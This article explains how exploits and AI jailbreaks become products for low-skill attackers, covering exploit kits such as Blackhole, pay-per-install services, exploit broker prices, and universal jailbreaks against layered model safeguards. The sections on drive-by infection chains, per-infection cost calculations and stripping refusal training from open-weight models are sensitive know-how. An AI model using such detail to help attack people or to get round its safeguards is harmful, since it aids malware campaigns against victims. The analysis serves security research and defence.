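# How exploits and jailbreaks become products for low-skill attackers

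## Exploits, jailbreaks and attackers without skill

An exploit is code, or sometimes only a malformed file or message, that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner does not want. A jailbreak is roughly the equivalent for AI chatbots, an input or procedure that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. Finding either usually takes skill, but using one that somebody else found may take almost none. Criminals have profited from that difference since the mid-2000s by selling exploits as kits, rentals and services to people who could not have written them. Since 2023, sellers have offered jailbreak prompts and jailbroken chatbots in a similar way.

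Security people noticed the asymmetry well before that. Coffee (1998), in *Strong Cryptography Can't Protect a Weak System*, reported on a talk by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. Schneier argued that an attack that may seem too exotic for ordinary intruders is hard only for the first person to do it. Everyone after that runs the first attacker's script, much as a 15-year-old can fire a pistol without knowing any ballistics.

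### Flaws, fixes and a hotel door

A hotel lock can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The example comes from *Class Breaks*, an essay Schneier published on his blog, Schneier on Security, in January 2017. Suppose every room in a hotel has an electronic lock with a design mistake that lets a card carrying certain data open any door. The mistake is the vulnerability, and the card, or the small program that writes such cards, is the exploit.

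The payload is the part of an attack that does what the attacker wants once the exploit has opened the way, such as code that copies files. The same exploit can work with different payloads. This matters for trade because a buyer can attach their own payload to an exploit that someone else wrote.

An exploit is a zero-day as long as the lock's maker has no fix, because the defenders have had zero days to repair the flaw. Once the maker publishes a fix, the same exploit becomes an n-day, and it still opens every door that the hotel has not updated. Publication may even make the flaw more dangerous for a while. Crypto-Gram (2001), Schneier's newsletter, traced how news of a vulnerability spreads from its finder to other specialists or to the hacker underground, with the danger growing as more people learn of it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, notes that attackers can sometimes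 build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or from the patch itself. Unskilled attackers mostly use n-days. Schneier wrote in 1998 that even the "teenage genius" hackers in the news were usually running someone else's script against a hole that specialists had long known about and an administrator had never closed.

### Safeguards on a hosted model

A hosted AI model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, and customers reach it over the internet. The developer therefore sees the messages and can change the system at any time. The developer's measures against misuse are called safeguards, and they come in layers.

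Refusal training adjusts the model itself so that it declines harmful requests, while filters are separate systems around the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic built from other language models, which it trained to tell harmful text from harmless. One checks what the user sends. The other checks the answer as the main model produces it, and cuts it off if the estimated harmfulness passes a threshold. The developer also monitors accounts for patterns of misuse and bans the people responsible. No single layer has to be perfect, because another layer will usually stop what it misses. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which stacked slices cover each other's holes.

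Much of this protection is separate from the model's capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations, and the one for general use has additional safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The separation is clearer with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of government testing, the user can switch off any filter and cheaply remove the refusal training with basic techniques.

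A jailbreak is any method that gets past a model's layers of safeguards. Some jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next, so the user has to keep inventing new ones, which is the part that takes skill. A universal jailbreak spares the user that work because it in effect turns the model into a version without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues define it as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information.

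Each part of that definition corresponds to a weakness of the person asking. The answers have to be reliable because people without training in a field cannot check them. They have to cover many steps of a complex process because these people may need help with nearly all of them. They also have to be specific because these people can't fill in the details themselves. This is why Anthropic set ten questions instead of one when it invited outsiders to break a guarded model. Participants did extract some harmful information, but nobody got fully detailed answers to more than six of the ten questions, and Sharma and colleagues did not count that as a universal jailbreak.

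Other testers define a universal jailbreak differently. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and describes it as a "reusable key". The UK AI Security Institute requires only that an attack work across a range of malicious requests to a given model. A claim to have found a universal jailbreak can therefore mean different things depending on who makes it.

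### Class breaks

The hotel locks were vulnerable to a class break, the computer security term for an attack that defeats every system of a kind. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock doesn't guarantee success with the next, even of the same design. With the electronic locks, one capable person can work out the attack, write software that carries it out, and give the software to any number of people who don't know how it works. If the locks are also on the internet, nobody even has to visit the hotel.

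Attackers can exploit a weakness at scale only if many targets share it and software can carry out the attack. All padlocks of one model may give way to the same bolt cutters, but somebody still has to cut them one at a time.

Schneier compares the change to the difference between two kinds of insurance risk. Burglaries and house fires hit scattered homes over the course of a year, while a flood hits the whole neighbourhood or nobody. Schneier on Security points out that the comparison is imperfect because attackers, unlike floods, deliberately look for class breaks and will reuse one until somebody fixes the flaw.

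A universal jailbreak on a popular hosted model is much like a class break, because every customer uses the same model behind the same filters. But the fix is easier to distribute. A lock maker has to get its fix onto every door, and n-days remain exploitable in hotels that are slow to install it. The developer of a hosted model changes its own servers, so the fix reaches every customer at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Developers of open-weight models lack the distribution advantage because they cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

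### The script kiddie

Attackers who rely on this reusable software have been called script kiddies since the late 1980s. The term is an insult, and forum users shorten it to "skid". The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* defines script kiddies as unskilled people of any age who break into computers with user-friendly tools that others developed. They can follow instructions even though they may not understand the technique.

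Attackers without skill had few tools to use in the 1980s. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes a tiny population of fairly skilled enthusiasts who met on bulletin boards and built their own tools. The web brought in larger crowds during the 1990s, and the unskilled attackers among them, known as skids, started with other people's programs and learned as they went. One early program was AOHell, which a 17-year-old from Pittsburgh released in 1994 for use against the online service AOL. It included a credit card number generator, a tool for flooding inboxes and basic instructions.

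By 2000, these attackers were common enough that the Honeynet Project published a guide to them, *Know Your Enemy*. It describes the script kiddie as "someone looking for the easy kill", who takes a small number of exploits and searches the entire internet for machines on which they work. Some "only know how to type 'go' at the command prompt". With one tool, the user only had to choose A, B or C for the size of the network to scan, start the program and come back several days later for the results. Because these attackers picked targets at random, being small and obscure was no protection. The Honeynet Project used the term more loosely than the textbook does. It included some advanced users who wrote their own tools, since they shared the strategy of hunting for easy targets.

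Schneier returned to script kiddies in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He argues that skill and ability were the same thing for most of history, and that computers have separated them. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. That was partly bravado, but whatever ability they had came from learning. Script kiddies had some of that ability without the learning, and the number of potential attackers rose as their tools spread.

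Schneier also thinks unskilled attackers are a different sort of attacker. He argues that long professional training instils a moral code along with the skill, which is why murderous doctors are so rare, and that people who get the ability without the training don't acquire the code. He offers no data for this, and another possible explanation is that years of study put off impulsive people. Either way, a tool that replaces the training removes a filter. The same worry is why AI companies' safety policies give attention to novices, people with little or no training in the field of the attack, whether hacking or biology.

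### From a working attack to a usable product

The rule that only the first attacker needs skill holds only if the script works for other people, and often it doesn't. Hughes and colleagues describe an early market in cybercrime tools that were so hard to use that a second market grew up in helping customers configure and run them. As the tools improved and became more standard, sellers found it more profitable to sell the tools and the help together as a service. In some lines of cybercrime, low-paid staff with almost no technical skill could then run the tools. This is commoditization, in which a capability becomes a standard product that a stranger can buy and use without its maker's skill. Exploit kits, which choose and deliver an exploit automatically, greatly advanced this process.

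Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that a tool exists, that somebody is selling it, and that it works for a buyer without skill. News reports about jailbreaks often treat them as a single claim.

The easiest thing to show is that an attack exists. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. An expert took 10 minutes to find one for one model, using a weakness that was already public. For another model, released six months later, the expert needed more than seven hours and a new attack, and the institute expects that a novice would have needed far longer. With FAR.AI's toolkit, an attacker could find a universal jailbreak for the weakest of four leading models for $58. FAR.AI found none for the strongest two and estimated that the search would cost more than $14,000. It cautions that these figures measure how hard an attack is to find,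 not its market price. Many attacks are never used outside the laboratory. Hughes and colleagues give the example of Rowhammer, which researchers know well but criminals hardly use. This intricate attack corrupts data in memory chips by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells.

An advertisement shows that a seller expects somebody to pay, but not that the product works. Unskilled buyers are the least able to tell whether it does, which is a problem throughout the trade in jailbroken chatbots. Tools can also reach novices without being sold. The programs that the Honeynet Project described were widely distributed and easy to use, and script kiddies in 2000 often didn't have to buy their tools.

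The third claim is the hardest to establish, especially for jailbreaks. A model that complies with a harmful request may still give an answer that is inaccurate or too hard for a novice to follow, and the UK AI Security Institute attaches that warning to its own measurements. In a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with hacking, Anthropic makes the related point that if a technique yields many outputs and only some are effective, the attacker still has to supply the expert judgment that the output was meant to replace.

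Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a tool than with what was already available, so it can disappear even if the tool stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious. Today the same output would score zero, since every scanner detects the flaw. For low-skill attackers, the baseline is a large stock of ready-made scripts, which Hughes and colleagues found more useful to them than AI coding tools.

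Anthropic's draft scale for grading how dangerous a jailbreak is suggests some properties that may make an attack work for someone who could never have made it. The scale adds up scores for capability gain (also called uplift), breadth, how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a running attack, and how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. But a dangerous jailbreak isn't necessarily a good product. Someone selling access by the month would first have to consider how long the jailbreak will survive, which has no score of its own. Assessors can consider it only afterwards, as one of several reasons to raise the final grade.

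## How exploit kits did the difficult work for their buyers

An exploit kit runs on a web server and attacks the browsers that load pages from it. If one of its exploits succeeds, the visitor's computer downloads and runs a malicious program, even though the visitor only opened a web page. Security researchers call this a drive-by download.

Someone who wants to steal bank passwords by exploiting browsers needs the exploits, visitors to use them on, and a program that steals passwords. Few people are good at all three, and kits let criminals buy the exploits from a specialist. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) called this trade exploit-as-a-service and measured how much malware it was spreading.

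### From a web page to an infected computer

A typical attack started when an intruder broke into a legitimate website and added code that redirected its visitors elsewhere. The kit's buyer had to find these visitors by breaking into websites, paying someone who already controlled hacked ones, or attracting people in another way, such as spam or malicious advertisements.

The browser then passed through a series of intermediate pages, which hid the kit's address. Grier and colleagues found that 99.8% of starting pages led to an exploit on a different domain, so attackers could keep using a compromised site after defenders blocked the server hosting the exploit. Over 40% of the starting domains led to more than one exploit domain. This may be because attackers kept replacing blocked servers, or because whoever controlled the site was selling its visitors to several criminals. The buyer had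 to arrange the redirection but didn't always have to write the code for it. Some kits generated it from a form, according to *A Criminal Perspective on Exploit Packs* (2011), for which the security company Team Cymru installed more than 40 kits.

The kit's author had already solved the hardest part, getting into the visitor's computer. The kit identified the operating system, the browser and plug-ins such as Flash, Java or a PDF reader, and chose an exploit to match. If the attack failed, it sent the visitor to a harmless page. *EKHUNTER* (Eshete, Alhuzali et al., 2015) surveyed 30 kits and called them "push-button" tools. The buyer didn't need to know which flaw the kit had used, or even what a browser flaw was. Most of the exploits were n-days, and MPack's developers got theirs largely by adapting other people's exploits.

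Once the exploit had succeeded, it fetched and ran a program that the buyer had to obtain and upload through the kit's control panel. Allodi, Kotov and Massacci point out in *MalwareLab* that this payload was completely independent of the kit. The kit also kept statistics on each infection, such as the victim's country and browser, which helped the buyer judge whether a campaign was working.

### From a box of software to a rented server

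Accounts differ on which kit came first. Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* names WebAttacker, from 2006, while Team Cymru's researchers remembered public releases in 2005. MPack is one of the better documented early kits because a developer described the business in an interview, The Register's *MPack developer on automated infection kit* (2007). Three Russian programmers started testing it in June 2006 and turned it into a commercial project two or three months later. It cost $700 to $1,000, including a year of support, and the team had a "marketing director". The developer said the project wasn't very profitable compared with other online activities, although some customers made huge profits.

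Installing a kit in those years took some technical skill. Team Cymru found that few kits came with installation instructions, and all of them needed a Linux web server and some familiarity with its software. Only about half included a file for setting up the database, so the researchers often had to work out its structure from the code by trial and error. One kit from 2006 had a button for creating the database, but the button didn't work. But once a kit was running, anyone with basic internet experience could use its control page.

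By 2010 some developers were setting up and running exploit kits for their clients, who then needed only a web interface, as Virus Bulletin's *Exploit kit explosion* (2010) describes. Team Cymru thought that kit developers had little patience in 2005 with customers who couldn't configure a server, but that in 2011 they wanted to sell to "non-technical fraudsters".

Sellers also had a reason to keep the software on their own machines, because anyone who bought a kit outright received its source code and could leak it or resell it under another name with small changes. Many sellers therefore tried to enforce licences. Phoenix, a popular kit, cost a flat $400 in November 2009 for use on a single domain, and later versions started at $2,200. Krebs on Security (2013) also reports that its maker had sold it at a base price of $2,200 until fairly recently. Some authors encrypted their code with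 a legitimate commercial product that could tie a copy to one internet address and make it expire on a set date. Buyers then had to install the decryption software as well, which made installation slightly harder.

Blackhole, which appeared in August 2010, offered a way around both problems. Customers could license the software for their own servers at $1,500 a year or rent a server with the kit already running on it. The author handled hosting, domain registration and exploit updates, and the price included full support. Customers who rented uploaded a program and sent visitors to the server.

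Grier and colleagues give the rent as $50 for an hour and up to $500 for a month, and call this range surprisingly narrow. The hourly figure is probably a mistake, because the seller's price list, which Szappanos (2012) reproduces in *Inside a Black Hole*, offers a 24-hour test for $50, a week for $200 and four weeks for $500. Threatpost (2012) also reported $50 a day for version 2.0 of the kit, with a limit of 50,000 visits. The monthly rental allowed 70,000 visits a day. The seller seems to have charged for capacity, much as an ordinary hosting company would.

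The updates mattered because exploits work on fewer computers as people install fixes. Szappanos lists ten versions of Blackhole in about two years, with no change in price. A copy of the code leaked in May 2011, probably from a server with an easily guessed administrator password. Security experts worried that other criminals would use the code to make many new kits, but that didn't happen, partly because the encryption had scrambled it so thoroughly.

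Team Cymru credited Blackhole's success to its well-designed control panel, which had clear icons and menus in English and Russian. The kit's exploits don't seem to explain its success, since Team Cymru found them almost identical to those in many other kits. The researchers inferred the control panel's role without surveying customers, but it is plausible that buyers who couldn't compare exploits chose a kit partly by how easy it was to use.

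Other sellers sought wealthier customers. Krebs on Security reported that a kit called Cool rented for $10,000 a month and that its customers included a gang spreading ransomware, which locks a computer until the victim pays. When Angler, the leading kit of the mid-2010s, declined in 2016, the seller of a rival called Neutrino raised its rent from $3,500 to $7,000 a month. Ease of use was standard by then, and customers with money were paying for exploits that worked on more computers.

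### What the buyer couldn't check

Customers who rented a kit also had to trust the seller's numbers. Team Cymru found that the control panel of a kit called Incognito had a setting that let the administrator "shave" a customer's traffic, which meant hiding some visitors from the customer and infecting them with the administrator's own program. In the researchers' test copy, the customer's page showed eight visits and six infections, while the administrator's page showed 11 visits.

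Advertised success rates were no more reliable. MPack's author claimed that 45 to 50% of attacks succeeded, according to a 2007 analysis by the security firm iDefense that the SANS Internet Storm Center republished. Allodi and colleagues reported that the usual claim for kits was 15 to 25%. When Team Cymru tried its collection of kits on a test machine running deliberately outdated software, the overall infection rate was 30%. Common reasons for failure were missing files and kits that attacked only visitors who arrived through the expected redirection.

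Allodi and colleagues tested the kits' quality more systematically. They ran ten of 34 leaked kits in an isolated laboratory against Windows machines with randomly chosen software from different years. They had the kits deliver a harmless program that reported back each time it ran, because they suspected that developers might inflate the statistics in the kits' own panels.

Eleonore infected about half of the machines with software from 2006 to 2008, the highest rate of any kit in any period. Six of the ten kits performed identically throughout, which suggests that some were copies or that one author was selling the same product under several names. Few buyers could have run this kind of test to learn which kits to avoid. The test also favoured the kits in one respect, because each victim stayed on the malicious page for a minute, while real people often close unwanted windows immediately.

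### Buying finished infections

Attackers who rented a kit still had to bring visitors to it. Some pay-per-install services did this for them too, and sold infected computers by the thousand. The client sent money and a program, and the service got the program running on as many machines as the client had paid for.

In *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), Caballero, Grier and colleagues studied this market by building software that imitated the services' downloaders. From August 2010 to February 2011, they collected more than a million copies of clients' programs from four services, through connections in 15 countries. Of the world's 20 most common malware families at the time, 12 used pay-per-install. A thousand infections cost $100 to $180 in the most sought-after countries, often the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the least popular, mostly in Asia.

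The services often bought infections from affiliates, who used whatever method they liked, including pirated software and drive-by downloads. Grier and colleagues describe a newer variant that used only drive-by downloads, in which the affiliates were website owners who supplied only visitors. One such service, SellMeYourTraffic, paid $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visits and advertised that it would take traffic of any quality. Another, the Russian service Traffbiz, gave webmasters a banner for their pages. Visitors from outside Russia saw an ordinary banner, but those in Russia ended up at a Blackhole server. Both services could use a kit author's exploits instead of writing their own.

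| Part of the attack | Buying a kit | Renting a server | Buying infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | Buyer | Buyer | Service and its affiliates |
| Server and installation | Buyer | Kit author | Service |
| Exploits | Kit author | Kit author | Service, often through a kit author |
| Malicious program | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |
| Making money from the infection | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |

Clients of pay-per-install services needed the least technical knowledge but also had the least control. Caballero and colleagues saw services install several clients' programs on the same computer. This made each infection less valuable, because the owner of a heavily infected computer is more likely to notice and clean it. Clients had great difficulty checking whether they were sharing a computer.

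### How much malware came through kits

Grier and colleagues wanted to know how much of the malware in circulation depended on this trade. Their main source was Google's Safe Browsing system, which visits suspicious pages with a browser and flags those that attack it. It supplied 77,353 starting URLs, on 16,302 domains, and the 4,967 distinct programs that the attacks installed. The researchers collected another 5,341 programs in spring 2012 by regularly visiting pages that volunteers had identified as Blackhole or Phoenix servers, which brought the total to 10,308.

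The researchers ran the programs on isolated Windows machines and grouped them by behaviour, such as the servers they contacted and the changes they made to the system. Analysts then identified the larger groups. The researchers recognised the kits by the format of their web addresses. Each customer ran a kit on a different domain, but the rest of the address kept the same format because they had all bought the same product. The researchers compared these formats with kit code they had obtained and with recordings of live attacks. They left the Blackhole and Phoenix collection out of this part because it would have inflated the shares of those two kits.

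Kits were behind more than 47% of the starting domains. Blackhole accounted for 28% of starting domains and 29% of the final domains, which hosted the attack. Incognito came second, with 10% and 13%. Another 49% of starting domains led directly to a malicious program, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a kit had been involved, so the true share could be much higher than 47%. In their summary, Grier and colleagues attribute 92% of the malicious URLs to nine kits, but judging by their detailed results, they appear to reach that figure only by including these unexplained cases.

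The 10,308 programs belonged to at least 32 malware families, including password stealers, fake antivirus products and programs that hijack searches. There were far more programs than families partly because criminals constantly repackage the same malware to get it past antivirus software, and each version counts as a distinct program. Blackhole distributed the widest variety of malware, which is good evidence that many separate criminals were using it. Most of the final domains that used kits (77%) delivered only one family, as one would expect if each customer had a server and a single program to spread. But 92% of the domains leading to Incognito delivered the same password stealer, SpyEye, so that kit may have had few customers despite its large share.

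These results show that kits were a major route for malware, but the study didn't measure how skilled the buyers were. The best evidence of their skill is indirect. Sellers kept offering rentals designed and priced for people who couldn't run a server, which suggests that such people were paying. But capable criminals and spies also save time by buying exploits. The ransomware gang renting Cool evidently did, and *BlueMoon Exploit Kit Chains Recent Chrome, Windows Zero-Days* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several espionage groups have adopted one kit that attacks Chrome and Windows.

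### What an infection cost

The prices from 2012 are good enough for a rough calculation. The example is illustrative and doesn't describe a real buyer. Suppose someone rented a Blackhole server for a month at $500 and obtained 100,000 visits at $1.60 per thousand, for another $160. If 10% of the visits led to an infection, the buyer would have 10,000 infected computers for $660, or 6.6 cents each. In general:

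cost per infection = (rent + visits × price per visit) ÷ (visits × success rate)

The success rate is the least reliable figure here. Grier and colleagues give a range of 9 to 14% for Blackhole, but they call it anecdotal because it comes from screenshots of the kit's control panel. Across that range, the cost falls from 7.3 to 4.7 cents. The screenshots may also overstate success, for the same reason Allodi and colleagues distrusted the kits' own statistics.

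The traffic price is probably too low, because $1.60 per thousand is what Traffbiz paid webmasters for Russian visitors, and a criminal buying from a middleman would presumably have paid more. At $3.00 per thousand, the highest rate SellMeYourTraffic offered its affiliates, an infection would cost 8 cents.

The number of visits makes a bigger difference to the cost per infection. Most of the $660 is rent, and 100,000 visits would use less than two days of the monthly allowance. A buyer who could use the full allowance every day for 31 days would pay about $4,000 for 217,000 infections, or less than 2 cents each. A buyer who could attract only 10,000 visits would pay more than 50 cents per infection.

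Pay-per-install services charged the equivalent of 10 to 18 cents per infection in the most expensive countries and under a cent in the cheapest, so 6.6 cents per infection with an exploit kit is plausible. At those prices, a buyer who wanted infections in the cheapest countries, and didn't care how they happened, would have spent less by buying installs than by using a kit.

The calculation omits several costs. The buyer needed a malicious program and had to keep antivirus software from recognising it. Eshete and colleagues mention a service that helped buyers avoid detection for $150 a month, which would add 1.5 cents to each of the 10,000 infections. Exploit domains lasted a median of only 2.5 hours, and changing the domain on a rented server cost $35 on Blackhole's price list. The buyer would also soon lose some infected machines as their owners cleaned them.

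Above all, the example leaves out the cost of turning infections into money. Cisco's security research group, Talos, estimated that one large Angler operation was earning more than $30 million a year in 2015, and SecurityWeek reported the figures behind the estimate. About 40% of attacks succeeded, infecting some 529,000 computers in a month. Of those, 62% received ransomware. The average demand was $300, and 2.9% of ransomware victims paid. That comes to about $2.9 million a month, in line with the annual estimate.

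That is about $5.40 per infection, far more than any of the costs above. Subtracting those costs to estimate profit would be wrong, because the figures come from different years and kits, and Cisco took the payment rate from a separate study by Symantec. Fewer than two infections in a hundred produced any payment. The profit depended on working ransomware and a way to collect ransoms, neither of which came with the kit.

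### The work left to the buyer

Attracting victims was harder than the price of traffic suggests. Grier and colleagues estimated the popularity of the starting sites from records of domain lookups, about three quarters of which came from a single American internet provider. The median site had 30 lookups a day in this data, while sites in the top 1% had more than 22,500, about a quarter as many as google.com. These numbers are better for comparing sites than for counting visitors, but they suggest that breaking into an ordinary small website brought a criminal very few visitors. The buyer needed many such sites, one popular site, or the money to buy visitors.

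*An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes criminals who use leaked iPhone exploit kits to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. They find victims through malicious advertisements and compromised websites. Criminals who are good at attracting and persuading people may not need an exploit. In a technique called ClickFix, a web page tricks visitors into running a malicious command themselves. *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in 2025, ClickFix accounted for 47% of the cases in which Microsoft's Defender Experts team investigated how attackers first got in.

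The buyer also had to choose a program that suited both the victims and the crime. A password stealer is of little use to someone who can't get money out of a bank account. The program needed maintenance too. In the pay-per-install market, clients often had to hide their own programs from antivirus software. Caballero and colleagues found that clients repackaged their programs every 11 days on average, and that some did so twice a day.

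Buyers who had no fraud scheme of their own could sell the infected computers to other criminals by using a dropper, a program that installs other people's malware for a fee. One dropper, ZeroAccess, accounted for 35% of the estimated traffic to the exploit domains that Grier and colleagues tracked. A buyer who used a dropper didn't need to know how to commit fraud, but gave up most of the profit. Even in the most expensive countries, clients of pay-per-install services paid at most 18 cents per infection, and the service took its share before paying the person who had supplied the computer.

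## Exploit brokers and how rare exploits become common

The exploits in kits were mostly n-days. Newer and more powerful exploits sell in a separate market, where a buyer may pay millions of dollars for an attack that only a handful of people know about. Unskilled attackers can't afford these exploits, and the sellers wouldn't want them as customers. Yet some of these exploits later appear in free tools that anyone can download.

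### What a broker does

An exploit broker buys exploits from the people who find them, checks that they work, and resells them, mostly to governments and their contractors. The check matters because a buyer can't judge an exploit without seeing it, and a seller who explains how it works has given it away. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) compares the customer to someone who says "bring me a rock" and has to pay for it before looking at it.

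Brokers keep their client lists short because every use of an exploit risks exposing it. An attack can crash the target's computer or leave traces that a security company later finds. Once the software's maker publishes a fix, the exploit loses most of its value for every client, including those who never used it, so buyers usually demand exclusivity.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, report that two groups of exploit developers said they had only three or four customers each. Some sellers leased their exploits, typically for about two years. One group estimated that half of its finished exploits were unsold because no customer had asked for them yet. Developers were wary of brokers, and one team had caught a broker reselling its exploits to several parties.

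Theft can also end exclusive access to an exploit. SecurityWeek reported that in February 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, a Russian broker that had acquired eight stolen zero-days from an executive at an American defence contractor.

### What different buyers pay

Finders can also sell to the software's maker. Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay people to report flaws so that the company can fix them. Ablon and Bogart put the average reward on bounty platforms at $300 to $650, compared with $50,000 to $100,000 for most exploits sold to governments. Governments pay more partly because they want a tool that works reliably on many versions of the software, while a bounty hunter can often stop after showing that a flaw is real. They are also paying the finder to keep the flaw secret.

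Top prices have risen a lot since then. Zerodium, a well-known broker of the 2010s, offered up to $2.5 million. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered up to $3 million in 2019 and $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. The $9 million was for an attack that takes over a phone through a text message without the owner doing anything. Security Affairs reports that Crowdfense also offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $3 million for Chrome exploits. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, a survey of price lists from early 2026 that includes Crowdfense's, says that exploits for edge devices, such as company firewalls, are much cheaper.

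The Russian broker Operation Zero offered $20 million for phone exploits, SecurityWeek reported. But the war in Ukraine and the sanctions on Russia may have inflated Russian prices by putting off many sellers, according to TechCrunch, as cited by 9to5Mac. Apple's programme paid at most $2 million at that time. In October 2025 Apple announced changes that could take a reward above $5 million with bonuses, so someone who reports a flaw to Apple instead of selling it to a broker gives up less money than before.

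These are all advertised maximums, and they don't show how often anyone is paid that much. Developers told Ablon and Bogart that people in the trade commonly exaggerate their prices to anyone who might publish them.

Exploits are cheaper on criminal forums. In May 2026 a seller asked $80,000 for a zero-day in Joomla, a system for managing websites, according to Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026). Two weeks later another seller asked $11,000 for what the advertisement called a 1-day, meaning a very recent n-day. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 1-day with mass shell access* (2026) reports that this seller claimed about 1,000 systems were vulnerable but didn't name the product.

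Buyers on these forums take a bigger risk. Antipov's *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (2026) describes a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of zero-day advertisements from January to October 2026. Some deals closed in under six hours. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers, and WordPress, mostly its plug-ins, for 15%. Only a quarter of the advertisements claimed that the exploit worked on current software versions. This is surprising for zero-days, though other sellers may not have mentioned it. BI.ZONE offered no independent confirmation of the sellers' claims. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) adds that 77% of the vulnerabilities on sale never received a public description, perhaps because they are still secret or because some of them never existed.

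### How long a zero-day stays secret

The price of an exclusive exploit depends partly on how soon somebody else will find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart could study this because a private group, which they call BUSBY, let them examine its exploits. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and left out another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share.

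Three analysts searched public databases, mailing lists and blogs for each flaw. They found that 79 were still unknown to the public and 83 had become known. The other 45 either had an uncertain status or had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code for other reasons.

The 127 exploits with complete dates lasted an estimated 6.9 years on average, from the flaw's discovery to its public disclosure. A quarter lasted 18 months or less, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a flaw that reliably predicted how long it would last. The exploits BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because more people already knew about them.

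They also estimated how often outsiders rediscover the flaws in a stock. If the owner removed publicly known flaws once a year, outsiders would typically have found and disclosed about 5.7% of the remaining flaws by the next check. The figure was below 1% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years.

These numbers seem to support keeping exploits secret, because the flaws a government reports will rarely be ones that somebody else was about to find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises two objections. The first is that the sample is small and may be unusual. The second is that it shows how often flaws become public, while critics of secrecy mostly worry about hostile governments finding flaws and saying nothing, which wouldn't appear in any public database.

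The figures also predate AI systems that can find flaws. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures doubled in 2026 and that half of the flaws found by AI let an attacker run code remotely. D'Antoine calls an unfixed flaw in software that AI models search heavily a "half-day", because buyers have to assume it won't last. If she is right, 6.9 years is a poor guide to how long flaws in popular software last today.

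### A forum for ordinary criminals

Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied a market much closer to the kit trade, a Russian forum that the study calls RuMarket. Allodi spent about six months building a credible identity and getting into it. Posts there from July 2010 to April 2017 advertised 89 exploits for 57 flaws, in 38 packages.

Most packages contained a single exploit, which the buyer had to adapt and deliver to victims. The median price of these standalone packages was $3,000 and the highest was $8,000. Kits were the easiest products to use and also the cheapest. Renting one cost a median of $400, and the typical kit had seven exploits. Kit rents fell over the period, while packages that combined an exploit with malware became more expensive.

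Nearly everything on sale was an n-day. In a sample of 19 advertisements, only one was for a zero-day, and it drew 44 replies but showed no sign of a sale. Sellers of n-days usually gave the flaw's number in a public catalogue, so buyers could look up what the flaw did and judge whether the seller's description was plausible. A zero-day has no catalogue entry, so buyers would have had to trust the seller.

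Forum rules created some of that trust. Moderators punished cheats, and most sellers used an escrow service, which holds the payment until the buyer has the goods. Allodi, Corradin and Massacci show in *Then and Now* that without effective rules, members of Carders.de, a failed German forum for stolen credit cards, couldn't tell swindlers from reliable traders.

Allodi also found that new standalone exploits reached the forum a median of 75 days after disclosure, while those that first appeared in a kit took a median of 294 days. Sellers were getting faster by about 30% a year. Older exploits generally sold for less, but the price fell steeply only for Java, which had just five standalone exploits.

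Allodi checked the flaws against the security company Symantec's records of large-scale attacks to find out which exploits attackers used. Of 78 exploits that had been on sale for at least a year, 66 were for flaws that appeared in those records. In Allodi's statistical model, the odds of finding a package's exploits in use roughly halved when its price doubled, and roughly doubled when the number of replies to its advertisement doubled.

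The comparison doesn't establish that the forum caused the attacks, because successful attacks may have prompted some of the replies. All 78 exploits were for sale, so it also can't measure how often attackers use flaws that nobody is selling. The result for price is still what one would expect if cheaper exploits reach more attackers.

### The route downwards

A rare exploit usually becomes common in stages. At first, a few clients use it against chosen targets. Then somebody notices an attack, or another researcher finds the flaw independently, and the software's maker publishes a fix. The fix protects everyone who installs it, but it also shows experts which part of the code was wrong.

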